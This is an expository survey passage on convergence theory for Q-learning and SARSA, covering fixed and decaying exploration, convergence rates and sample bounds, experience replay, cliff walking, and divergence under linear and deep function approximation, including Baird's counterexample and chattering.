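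Under such a policy the chance of taking the top-ranked action never changes, but which action is on top can. Theorem 2 establishes that SARSA converges anyway, under the same conditions on the table, rewards and step sizes as before. Its limit, Q̄, is the only solution of

Q̄(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_i T(i) · [i-th largest entry of Q̄ for s′]

The contraction argument limits how far the largest entry can change. The same limit holds for the second largest entry, the third largest and so on, and for any average of these entries with fixed weights. Multiplying by γ then gives a contraction, as in Q-learning, but towards Q̄ instead of Q*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise states that SARSA with constant ε converges to the values of ε-greedy behaviour.

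The 2022 analysis of SARSA with linear function approximation nevertheless states that nothing is known about table-based SARSA when the policy does not change with the time step. This seems to conflict with Theorem 2, which covers ε-greedy exploration with a constant ε.

A restricted policy ranks the actions in each state and then chooses among them with the probabilities T(i). By Theorem 3, ranking the actions by the limit Q̄ gives the best restricted policy. To prove this, Singh and colleagues built a second MDP in which the agent chooses a whole ranking instead of an action. On the two-button machine with ε = 0.1, ranking A first gives an average reward of 0.95 per step, and ranking B first gives 0.05. The best choice in the second MDP is therefore always to rank A first, for a return of 9.5.

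In general, the best ranking in any state gives the largest probability to the highest-valued action, the next largest to the next highest, and so on. The equation for Q̄ uses the same ranking, so the optimal values of the second MDP and the values of ranking by Q̄ both solve it. Because the equation has only one solution, these values are equal. If every T(i) is positive, the agent explores forever and SARSA finds the best restricted policy.

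### Boltzmann exploration at a fixed setting

The theorem for ranks does not cover Boltzmann exploration with constant β, because the probabilities depend on the Q-values themselves as well as their order. Singh and colleagues conjectured that SARSA's convergence result does not hold in this case. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) found an example that supports this conjecture.

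Raising an entry raises the Boltzmann average both because the entry is larger and because the agent chooses that action more often. With β = 1 and entries of 2 and 0, the average is 1.76. Raising the 2 to a 3 increases the average by about 1.10, to 2.86. With γ = 0.98, the target still rises by about 1.07, more than the change of 1 in the entry, so an update can enlarge an error.

Asadi and Littman's example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. It has two fixed points for a range of β, and at β = 16.55 their SARSA agent kept moving between them. That run used a constant step size of 0.1, which would keep noisy entries moving anyway. The two fixed points are stronger evidence because Asadi and Littman found them using exact average updates, without noise. Smaller steps might let the table settle, but would not guarantee that it always settled at the same fixed point. Asadi and Littman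 proposed another way of averaging, mellowmax, which never enlarges a difference between tables and so restores a single fixed point.

Under Theorem 1, Boltzmann exploration does not cause this problem if β grows on the required schedule, because the extra term then goes to zero regardless of its form. The form of exploration matters only if exploration continues indefinitely.

### When the best action depends on exploration

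In Singh and colleagues' three-state example, described earlier, the better action in state y changes from r to l when half of the agent's actions are exploratory. (The paper labels both of the values without exploration "r", but the lower one, 74.9, belongs to l.) Exploration lowers the value of the best action at y by about 17 points, and choosing l instead of r reduces that loss by only 0.2.

The reversal can be much larger. Suppose action l at y gives a reward of 8 and ends the round, while r gives no reward and leads to z. At z, l gives a reward of 10 and r gives −20. Both actions at z end the round, and each new round starts at y. With γ = 0.9 and ε-greedy exploration, SARSA's entries at y converge to the following values.

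| ε | Value of l at y | Value of r at y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | r |
| 0.05 | 8 | 8.33 | r |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7.65 | l |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.25 | l |

The row for ε = 0 gives the optimal values, which SARSA approaches only if exploration decays toward zero but never stops. SARSA ranks r first when ε is below about 0.074 and l first when it is above. A Q-learning agent ranks r first at every ε, because its table converges to Q*. With ε = 0.5, acting on Q-learning's ranking yields an average return of 3.69 from y, while acting on SARSA's yields 6.56. A SARSA agent with a GLIE schedule may rank l first for a long time and switch to r once exploration at z has become rare and its table entries have adjusted.

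Singh and colleagues credited the point about exploration and best actions to Sutton and Barto's textbook and to John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, later studied policies that are optimal given a fixed amount of exploration, using a substitute MDP much like the one behind Theorem 3. They proved that such a policy never does worse if the agent explores less after learning it. In the example, an agent that learned with ε = 0.5 and then stopped exploring would take l at y and get 8, which is more than 6.56 but less than the optimum of 9. Shani and colleagues also showed that this guarantee can fail when the agent explores by adding random noise to a continuous action, such as a steering angle.

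They also bounded the loss from exploring. Let L be the most that an agent can lose, from any state, by acting at random once and optimally from then on. If the agent learns exactly the best policy for a given ε and keeps exploring, its loss is at most εL/(1 − γ). On the two-button machine, L is 0.5, so ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.5, which equals the actual loss of 10 − 9.5. A single irreversible mistake can make L large, and then even a little exploration may cause a large loss.

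Permanent exploration is supposed to keep the agent able to adapt, but Theorem 2 also requires the step sizes to shrink towards zero. Singh and colleagues called this combination "somewhat self-contradictory" because the agent goes on exploring but in the limit can learn nothing from what it finds. With step sizes of 1/(k+1), the ten-thousandth try of an action moves its entry by only about 0.01% of the distance to the target. If the task changed at that point, the agent would keep taking exploratory actions but learn little from them. Constant step sizes would let it adapt, but its entries would never settle when rewards or transitions are noisy.

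### Lookup tables and single steps

Singh and colleagues described their results as very basic because the results apply only to lookup tables and do not seem to extend naturally to on-policy methods that learn from several steps at once. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives a convergence result for SARSA with values that are linear in shared parameters, but the result no longer applies if exploration decreases to zero, as it must for SARSA to approach Q*.

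The single-step restriction excludes targets that combine the rewards from several later steps with an estimate from the table. Such targets can spread information about a reward through the table faster, but they also depend on more of the agent's choices, including exploratory ones. Retrace(λ), the off-policy algorithm introduced in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016), handles this by reducing the weight of later steps when the agent takes actions that the policy it is learning about would take less often than the agent does.

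For Retrace(λ) to converge, the policy it learns about has to become greedy, but the agent's behaviour does not. Munos and colleagues believed it was the first online multi-step, off-policy algorithm proved to converge to Q* without the GLIE assumption. With the same argument, they also proved that Watkins's multi-step version of Q-learning converges, which had been an open problem since his 1989 thesis.

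## How long convergence takes, and how the agent behaves meanwhile

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and SARSA do not bound the number of steps an agent needs. An agent can meet every condition of the theorems and still have value estimates that are almost as wrong after a billion steps as they were at the start.

### One state, one action

Suppose a task has one state and one action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state. The true action value is 0, but the table's only entry starts at 1. The agent uses a step size of 1/t at step t. There is no noise and nothing to choose between, so Q-learning and SARSA make the same update:

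Q ← (1 − 1/t) Q + (1/t) γQ = [1 − (1 − γ)/t] Q

Multiplying these factors together gives an error that falls roughly as t^(−(1−γ)). With γ = 0.99, that is t^(−0.01), which is still 0.87 after a million steps and 0.81 after a billion. To cut the error tenfold from any point, the agent needs about 10^100 times as many steps as it has already taken.

With a step size of 1/t, the entry is the plain average of all the targets so far. Averaging removes noise, but here each target is 99% of whatever the entry was at the time, and the earliest and worst targets always count as much as the latest ones. With step sizes that shrink more slowly, the weight of those early targets falls faster.

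| Step size at step t | Steps until the error is a tenth of its starting size |
|---|---|
| 1/t | about 10^100 |
| 1/t^0.8 | about 230 million |
| 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 900 |

All three schedules meet the two conditions on step sizes. The last one converges so quickly because it is eventually close to 100/t, and the 100 cancels the factor 1 − γ = 0.01. The error after t steps is then exactly 100/(100 + t). A constant step size of 0.1 would take about 2,300 steps, but in a noisy task the entry would never settle.

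A wrong value does no harm when there is only one action. If there is a second action, "leave", which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the round, the best policy is to leave at once, since staying earns nothing. With a step size of 1/k for the k-th try of each action, the first try of "leave" sets its entry to exactly 0.5. The entry for staying starts at 1 and takes about 10^30 tries to fall below 0.5. Until then, the greedy policy is to stay forever.

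Nanda and Chen give a general bound on the reward lost to errors in the table. If no entry is wrong by more than x, acting greedily on the table loses at most 2γx/(1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 198x, so it guarantees a loss below 1 only if every entry is correct to within about 0.005.

### Rates and sample sizes

The one-state rate is also guaranteed for larger tasks, under narrower conditions than convergence requires. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvari, 1997) assumes bounded rewards, a step size of one over the visit count, and state-action pairs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. R is the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. For γ above 1/2, the error eventually falls at least as fast as t^(−R(1−γ)), or as √(log log t / t) if R(1−γ) is 1/2 or more. The second rate is close to that of an average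 of noisy measurements.

With equal sampling, R is 1 and the exponent is the same as in the one-state task. If one pair comes up ten times as often as another, R is 0.1, and with γ = 0.99 the guaranteed exponent drops to 0.001. This is only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may fall faster. Szepesvari expected a more complicated definition of R to make the bound tight. If an agent's behaviour becomes optimal, the fraction of steps on which it takes inferior actions approaches zero, so R is zero and the theorem no longer applies, though Szepesvari expected the same rates to hold.

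In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) compared step sizes of 1/t and 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1. The time to reach a given accuracy grows polynomially in 1/(1 − γ) for 1/t^ω but exponentially for 1/t, and they proved with a simple example that the exponential growth for 1/t is unavoidable. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

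Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, list the corresponding bounds. They concern an idealised setting in which a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. Let N be the number of pairs and ξ the largest error allowed in any entry. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

Step size 1/t: 2^(1/(1−γ)) · N / [(1 − γ)^4 ξ²]

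Step size 1/t^ω: N · { [1 / ((1 − γ)^4 ξ²)]^(1/ω) + [1/(1 − γ)]^(1/(1−ω)) }

In the second formula, the first term is the time needed to average out noise, and the second is the time needed for errors in the initial estimates to fade. Raising ω reduces the first term but increases the second. At ω = 0.8, both terms grow as the fifth power of the effective horizon, which is the best balance as far as the horizon is concerned. The one-state task has no noise, so only the second term matters there.

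Li and colleagues improved on both. They proved that Q-learning needs on the order of N/[(1 − γ)^4 ξ²] samples, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.1, this is about 10^10 samples of every pair. The step size can follow a schedule like the last one in the table or be a small constant chosen to suit the length of the run.

Li and colleagues used a task with four states to prove that no analysis can remove the fourth power. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) had already predicted the fourth power for one hard problem. In one state of Li and colleagues' task, the agent has two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually leads back to the same state, but occasionally leads to a dead end with no further reward. The two actions have the same true value, but their estimates are noisy, and Q-learning's target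 uses the higher estimate. The target is therefore too high on average, and the excess carries over into later targets.

When every state has only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the number of samples needed grows with only the third power of the horizon. Methods that first estimate P and R and then solve the Bellman equation have the same scaling even when there are many actions. In the example with γ = 0.99, they would need about a hundredth as many samples as Q-learning.

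A real agent can't sample every pair at once. For a single agent following one fixed exploring policy, Li and colleagues replaced N with 1/d_min, where d_min is the fraction of steps spent on the rarest pair. They also added a term for how long the starting state keeps influencing the agent. If d_min is 0.001, the earlier figure becomes about 10^13 steps. These are all worst-case figures, and an easy task may take far fewer steps.

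### Exploration that follows the table

Most agents change their policy as they learn, because they explore around whichever action currently looks best. Nanda and Chen proved a finite-time bound for Q-learning agents of this kind. Their agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise chooses by softmax over its current Q-values. The step size, ε and the softmax temperature are constant. Earlier analyses assumed that every policy the agent might adopt would keep visiting every part of the task at a reasonable rate. Nanda and Chen assumed only that some policy lets the agent get from any state to any other.

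The expected squared error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to the step size. The number of steps needed for accuracy ξ grows as 1/ξ², as it does under a fixed policy, but the dependence on exploration is much worse. If there are m actions, each chosen with probability at least ε/m, and the agent can get between any two states within h steps, the bound contains the factor (m/ε)^(4h+2). With two actions, ε = 0.1 and h = 10, it is about 4 × 10^54.

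Such a figure is a poor guide to how long a typical run takes. It is large because the greedy action may lead away from the states the agent has yet to learn about. The agent might then need ten particular exploratory actions in a row to reach a state ten steps away, and the probability of that is about 10^−13.

Nanda and Chen also bounded the gap between the agent's behaviour and the best policy. Part of this gap shrinks with the errors in the table, and part remains for as long as the agent explores at a constant rate. A smaller ε reduces the permanent part but slows learning. The form of the bound is more informative than its size, because the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a permanent gap of about 35, although no two policies can differ by more than 20 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. On the two-button machine, the actual gap is 0.5.

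The proof requires a policy that changes smoothly with the table. An ε-greedy policy jumps whenever a different action becomes the highest-valued one in a state, and Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning that covers ε-greedy exploration. The finite-time results for SARSA also require every policy to reach every part of the task quickly.

The starting values can matter as much as the exploration rate. Lim and DeJong tested ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.05, and found that optimistic starting values could speed up learning exponentially. If an untried action has a high entry, the agent tries it even when choosing greedily. They concluded that a polynomial bound that ignored starting values was probably unattainable. But optimistic values help only if the agent can also unlearn them. In the stay-or-leave task, an optimistic entry combined with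 a step size of 1/t keeps the greedy policy wrong.

### A transition the agent hardly ever sees

*Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) studies a task that is difficult because of a single rare event. The task has two parts, and the agent can cross between them only from one state in each part, with a small probability. Everything else is deterministic. The optimal values for the whole task differ from those for either part alone by at least D.

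The length of the run was fixed first, at 20,000 steps or 100 times the time needed to try everything in one part, whichever is longer. Crossings were then made so rare that a run contains 1.73 on average. With probability at least one half, some entry is still wrong by D/2 or more at the end of the run. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because a longer run would contain more crossings.

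Watkins and Dayan's card game, in which play continues only with older cards, illustrates the failure. If the agent first crosses from the first part of the task to the second late in the run, the card recording that step lies near the top of the deck. The older cards for the first part lead only to other cards from the first part, so the values the agent computed before the crossing are those of a task in which the two parts are not connected.

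Szlak and Shamir's theorem is about an error in the values, although they describe this as a failure to reach the optimal policy. The policy is wrong only if the error changes which action ranks highest. This could happen if the second part held a large reward, so that the agent should wait near the link for a chance to cross, but it followed its table to a small reward elsewhere.

Experience replay can correct the values. The agent stores each transition and later updates its table from the stored transitions as if they had just happened. In the card game, this puts copies of old cards on top of the deck, so what the agent learned from the crossing can spread to states it visited long before. Szlak and Shamir proved that, with probability at least one half, enough replay after the same run brings every entry as close to Q* as desired.

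That guarantee assumes that the agent replays transitions about as often as they occur in the real task. One or two crossings are too few to estimate that frequency well. If the true average is 1.73 crossings per run, an agent that records one crossing would underestimate the frequency by about 40%, and one that records three would overestimate it by about 70%. In roughly 18% of runs, the agent would record no crossings and so have none to replay.

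The quality of the stored record also limits the quality of the updates that replay adds. In Szlak and Shamir's experiments on 20-by-20 grids, agents with replay needed fewer environment steps but more total updates. Replay batches that started small and grew over time worked better than batches of constant size, as one would expect if early records represent the task poorly.

### Walking along a cliff

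Exploration itself causes some of the losses during learning, however accurate the table is. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with cliff walking, a task on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are undiscounted, and the Q-learning and SARSA agents both use ε-greedy exploration with ε fixed at 0.1.

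The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves and gives a return of −13. Q-learning learns this route. SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 moves if it follows the top row. Yet in Sutton and Barto's runs, SARSA's return settled at about −25 per episode and Q-learning's at about −50.

In each of the ten cells above the cliff, an agent on the edge route has a 2.5% chance of stepping down by accident, so its chance of falling somewhere along the route is 22%. In Q-learning, a fall lowers only the entry for stepping down from that cell, and the entries that lead to the cell stay high. In SARSA, the accidental steps enter the targets, so the entries for the whole edge route decrease. This is the same effect as in the three-state example, but with a much larger difference in reward.

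If both agents stopped exploring once they had learned these routes, Q-learning's agent would do better, because it would walk the edge without slipping. A little exploration reverses this. The route one row further from the cliff takes two more moves than the edge route. The edge route adds about 10 × ε/4 falls per attempt, and each fall lowers the return by about 107, including the wasted moves. By this rough estimate, the edge route is better only when ε is below about 0.0075.

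As ε fades towards zero, both agents should end up on the edge route, but SARSA's agent may take a very long time to switch. (The SARSA theorem given earlier requires γ below 1, so it does not strictly cover this undiscounted task.) Suppose ε = 0.5/n(s), the kind of schedule that Singh and colleagues proved to be GLIE. Between its thousandth and millionth visits to a cell on the upper route, the agent steps down from that cell less than once on average, so it gets few chances to learn that the edge has become safe. The schedule also counts visits to each state separately, so ε in an edge cell falls below 0.0075 only after 67 visits to that cell.

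Fading exploration greatly reduces the number of falls. Over a million attempts along the edge with ε fixed at 0.1, a Q-learning agent falls about 220,000 times. With ε = 0.5/n(s), exploration would cause about 18 falls if the agent passed through each edge cell a million times. But the number keeps growing, because infinite exploration means trying every action infinitely often, including the step off the cliff. A designer who rules out that step prevents the falls, but the agent then no longer meets the theorem's conditions for the full task.

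## What happens when values are approximated

Most real tasks have too many state-action pairs for a lookup table. The agent could neither store all the entries nor visit them. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula whose parameters, or weights, many states share. In the simplest kind, linear function approximation, the designer describes each pair by a list of numbers, its features, and the agent learns one weight per feature:

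Q(s,a) = φ₁(s,a) w₁ + φ₂(s,a) w₂ + …

After each step the agent changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α [target − Q(s,a)] φᵢ(s,a)

Q-learning and SARSA keep their usual targets. A lookup table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With any other features, correcting the value of one pair also changes the values of pairs that the agent may not have visited for a long time, or ever.

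### A projection after every update

Tabular Q-learning converges because the Bellman operator T is a contraction, which means it shrinks the largest error in the action values Q. When state-action pairs share weights, usually no choice of weights produces the values TQ exactly. The agent can only move towards the best fit, which has the smallest average squared error when each pair counts in proportion to how often the agent updates it. Replacing TQ with this fit is a projection. It never increases distances under that weighted average, but it can increase the largest error, so the two steps together can make the errors larger.

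Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this in 1996 with an example that has a single weight, w. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and there is one action and no reward. The estimated values are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 gives them exactly.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and w starts at 1, so the estimates are 1 and 2. Applying T gives 1.8 for both states, and the largest error falls from 2 to 1.8. But no w gives 1.8 for both. If the two states count equally, the best fit is

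w = (1 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.8) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08

The estimates are now 1.08 and 2.16, so the largest error has grown from 2 to 2.16. Every further round adds another 8%.

The combined step in this example has a fixed point, w = 0, but in general it may have none or several, as Lee and Lim (2026) point out in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

### Where the updates happen

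An actual learner takes small steps instead of computing the best fit. With only one action, Q-learning and SARSA make the same updates. If the agent updates only at state 1, the target is 2γw and

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200. w grows this way for any γ above 1/2. Shrinking step sizes don't prevent divergence if their sum is infinite, because the product of the growth factors is then infinite too. The same condition allows updates to a table to erase the effect of its starting values.

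An update at state 2 has the opposite effect:

w ← w + 2α(2γw − 2w) = [1 − 4α(1 − γ)] w

This multiplies w by 0.96. An agent that follows the transitions visits state 1 once and state 2 at every later step, so w shrinks towards its correct value. If the agent restarts from state 1 every ten steps, the ten updates together multiply w by 1.08 × 0.96⁹, or about 0.75. But if it alternates updates between the two states, w grows by about 4% per pair of updates.

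In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro give a short general argument, which they credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. With zero rewards, the average update changes the squared size of the weights in proportion to

γ E[Q(s,a) Q(s′,a′)] − E[Q(s,a)²]

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, a′ is the action it takes next, and its visit frequencies have settled. The next state-action pair then has the same distribution as the current one, so Q(s′,a′)² and Q(s,a)² have the same average. The average of Q(s,a)Q(s′,a′) cannot exceed that value. The expression is therefore at most −(1 − γ)E[Q(s,a)²], and the weights shrink on average. If updates happen only at state 1, however, the next value is always twice the current one, and the expression is 1.8w² − w² = 0.8w², which is positive.

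With rewards, the same argument shows that when an agent evaluates a fixed policy from its own experience, its value estimates converge to a single point. According to Melo and colleagues, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that these estimates become gradually less accurate as the features represent the true values less well.

### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published a larger example of divergence in 1995. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states, eight weights, no rewards and a γ of 0.99. The agent learns the value of always taking the action that leads to state 7. But six times out of seven it takes another action, which leads at random to one of states 1 to 6, so it visits all seven states equally often.

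The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for states 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the estimates are 3 for the first six states and 12 for state 7. The target for each of the six is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so updates there raise w₈. The estimate for state 7 rises by twice as much as w₈, which raises the targets for the other six. Updates at state 7 push w₈ down, but only weakly, because the target there is 1% below the estimate. The weights grow without limit, although setting them all to zero would give exactly the right values.

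Both examples combine bootstrapping (using an estimate in the target), off-policy data and function approximation, a combination that researchers call the deadly triad. In the two-state example, removing any one of them prevents the divergence:

- Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, 0, and each update at state 1 multiplies w by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the agent spends enough time at state 2 to shrink w.
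- With a separate entry for each state, updates at state 1 leave the value of state 2 alone, so the target stays where it is.

Q-learning with function approximation has all three ingredients whenever the agent explores. SARSA learns from its own behaviour, and its typical failure is milder.

### Approximations that keep the contraction

Some ways of sharing values cannot enlarge the largest error. One is state aggregation, which groups states and gives each group a single value. An average of several targets is never further from the truth than the worst of them, so applying T and then averaging still shrinks the largest difference between two sets of values by a factor of γ. In the two-state example, a single value v for both states would become 0.9v.

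Gordon used this in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (1995) to prove that Q-learning with state aggregation converges to a point if the agent follows one fixed exploring policy. (Gordon called the algorithm "sarsa", but its target uses the action that looks best in the next state.) The limit's distance from Q* depends on how well the groups can represent Q* and how often the agent visits the rarest pair. If the groups can represent Q* exactly, the limit is Q*.

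*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends this idea to continuous states. One operator turns the learned coefficients into action values, and another compresses the updated values back into coefficients. Neither may increase the largest difference between its inputs, so the combined update has a single fixed point. Wang's two algorithms approach this point using one unbroken stream of experience, and their error after n steps falls roughly as 1/√n.

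The fixed point can still differ from Q*. If compressing and reconstructing Q* causes an error of at most e, the contraction argument bounds the error of the fixed point by e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the representation could become an error as large as 10 in the values.

### Chattering between policies

Gordon also found that aggregation does not guarantee convergence to a point if the agent's policy depends on its current values. In his example, the agent starts at a fork. One branch leads to a final step with a reward of −1, and the other to a final step with a reward of −2. The two final steps share one value. The agent makes no choices after the fork, so Q-learning and SARSA again make the same updates.

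With ε = 0.1, the shared value moves towards 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) = −1.05 while the −1 branch looks better, and towards −1.95 while the −2 branch does. Both branches lead to the same shared value, so their average targets are always equal, and small fluctuations decide which branch looks better. Each branch looks better infinitely often, so the shared value keeps moving back and forth.

This behaviour is called chattering. Letting the step size fall to zero slows the swings but does not end them. *Does DQN Learn?* (2022) re-examines the example and describes chattering in both the values and the policy. As the policy swings, the ε-greedy agent's average reward moves between −1.05, when it prefers the better branch, and −1.95, when it prefers the worse one. A tabular agent would store separate values of −1 and −2 for the final steps and would soon rank the branches correctly.

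In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), Gordon proved that the weights of SARSA with linear function approximation converge with probability 1 to a bounded region, though not necessarily to a point within it. The proof covers a version that changes its ε-greedy policy only between episodes. Within an episode, each update therefore pulls the weights, on average, towards the point that SARSA would reach if it kept that policy. A finite task with fixed ε has only finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some sphere contains all these points. Far enough outside that sphere, the average update under every policy pulls the weights inwards.

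Gordon acknowledged that the region is so large that the proof gives little reason to expect useful values. He suggested that tighter bounds might be possible when only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period, which he said often happens in practice. The proof also covers a related algorithm used in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, but not the program itself, which used a neural network.

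### SARSA with a smoothly changing policy

The chattering occurs because an ε-greedy policy changes abruptly. Several proofs of convergence to a point assume instead that the policy changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. Specifically, no action's probability changes by more than a Lipschitz constant L times the size of the change in the weights.

Perkins and Precup (2002) studied a version that holds each policy fixed until it is fully evaluated, then computes a new policy from the result. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, by Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, summarises their argument. If L is small enough, two different policies lead to new policies that are closer together than the originals, so the whole cycle is a contraction and converges to a point. In theory, though, each evaluation may take infinitely many steps.

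Melo and colleagues removed this waiting period. Their agent updates its policy at every step and tries every action with at least some fixed probability. For any fixed policy, the average update pulls the weights towards a point at some minimum rate c, by the earlier argument about visit frequencies. Changing the policy moves that point, but this disturbance is proportional to L. If L is small enough, the pull is stronger than the disturbance, and the weights converge to a single point with probability 1. *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (2023) proves a similar result for tasks of random length. Zou and colleagues (2019) added a rate of convergence for a version that pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball of fixed size.

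None of these results shows that the limit is close to optimal. The limiting weights approximate the values of the exploratory policy they produce, as well as the features allow. The condition on L can also rule out useful policies. For example, if an agent uses softmax exploration with a temperature of 10, mixed with 10% random actions, and has two actions with estimates between −1 and 1, it takes the action with the higher estimate at most about 54.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combined conditions of Zou's theorem keep the policy close to random choice.

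The theorem that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 limits the product of L and the largest reward, so it allows a steep policy if the rewards are small enough. Like Zou and colleagues, they keep the weights inside a ball. The weights converge in expectation to a smaller ball around a particular point, but this smaller ball may still be large. Zhang and colleagues stress that the theorem covers only the size of the weights, not how well the agent performs.

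Zhang and colleagues also tried the fork example with softmax exploration. At a temperature of 0.01, the values chattered. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, the chattering disappeared. With rewards four times as large, the values chattered but did not diverge. Each curve came from a single run. The result with small rewards suggests that values may converge to a point under more conditions than their theorem covers.

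### Linear Q-learning: a point or a bounded set

For Q-learning with linear function approximation, or linear Q-learning, Melo and colleagues also proved convergence to a point, under a condition that is hard to meet. The agent follows a fixed policy. For some η > 0, every set of weights v and every greedy policy that any weights could produce must satisfy

E[(φ(s,a)·v)²] ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² E[(φ(s,a*)·v)²]

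where a is the agent's action and a* the greedy one. In other words, the agent's data must cover whatever the greedy policy would do. If all features have the same length, γ must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Even a lookup table with two actions per state meets the condition only if γ is below 1/2, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. The condition is therefore far from necessary. The original version of the paper, from 2008, had a weaker condition without the factor of 2, which Melo and colleagues later corrected.

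Lee and Lim give a different test. The maximum in Q-learning's target makes the average update switch between linear maps as the greedy actions change. If every long sequence of these maps shrinks errors, the average update has a single fixed point and converges to it exponentially fast. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since the real updates may never follow the worst sequence.

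More recent work drops convergence to a point and asks only that the weights stay bounded. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that linear Q-learning achieves this with a suitable exploring policy. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. Like Nanda and Chen's agent, theirs mixes softmax exploration with a fraction ε of random actions. Once the weights exceed a certain size, the softmax depends only on their direction, so doubling all the weights leaves the action probabilities unchanged. With step sizes of α/(t + t₀), and after some initial period, the average squared size of the weights satisfies

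E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. The influence of the starting weights fades and the constant B₃ remains. The theorem allows the weights to move about forever as long as their average squared size respects this bound, and it does not limit their distance from weights that would represent Q* well. For a lookup table, the same method gives convergence to Q*.

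The new theorem does not contradict Baird's example, because the agent there follows a fixed policy unrelated to its values. The theorem requires ε to be small and the softmax to be steep, so that the agent mostly takes the greedy action. The agent's data then come from nearly the same policy as the greedy one in Q-learning's target, so the argument about visit frequencies nearly applies.

Liu and colleagues also ran their method for 1,500 steps on what they call Baird's counterexample, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs. In their description of the task, however, every action leads to state 7, so an agent that follows these transitions stays there after its first step. The runs therefore do not reproduce the mismatch that causes divergence in the textbook version.

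Their follow-up, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025), strengthens the result from averages to individual runs. This requires more than an inward pull on average. Suppose a quantity shrinks by a fraction (n+1)^(−3/4) at step n, but with probability 1/(n+1) also jumps up by (n+1)^(1/4). On average it moves down whenever it is above 1. But the jump probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the jumps never stop, and they keep getting larger.

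Linear Q-learning cannot jump like this, because each update changes the weights by at most a multiple of the step size times the weights' current size. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the weights converge to a bounded set with probability 1. For step sizes proportional to 1/t^0.9, their general theorem guarantees that the distance to the set falls faster than t^(−ζ) for any ζ below 0.175. At that rate, reducing the distance tenfold could take about 500,000 times as many steps.

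The divergence of linear Q-learning has been attributed mainly to a feedback loop in which growing weights make the agent greedier, so that it exploits its own errors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the weight in the two-state example grows even though the agent has no choice of action.

Kane and colleagues (2023) showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the features can represent Q* exactly. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

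### What is proved about deep networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network learns its own features, so the theorems for linear approximation don't cover it. Designers add several techniques to keep training stable, and the two-state example shows what each can do.

A target network is a copy of the weights that the agent uses to compute targets and refreshes only occasionally. If the agent updates both states equally often and fits w completely before each refresh, the process is the repeated projection from the start of this section, and w still grows by 8% per refresh. A target network alone makes the growth slower per update but does not stop it.

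A target network can even cause divergence. Lee and Lim give an example with two states whose values are w and −10w. Ordinary linear Q-learning, using average updates and a step size of 0.1, reaches the correct weight in one step. With a target network, fitting the weight completely before each refresh multiplies it by about −4 per refresh.

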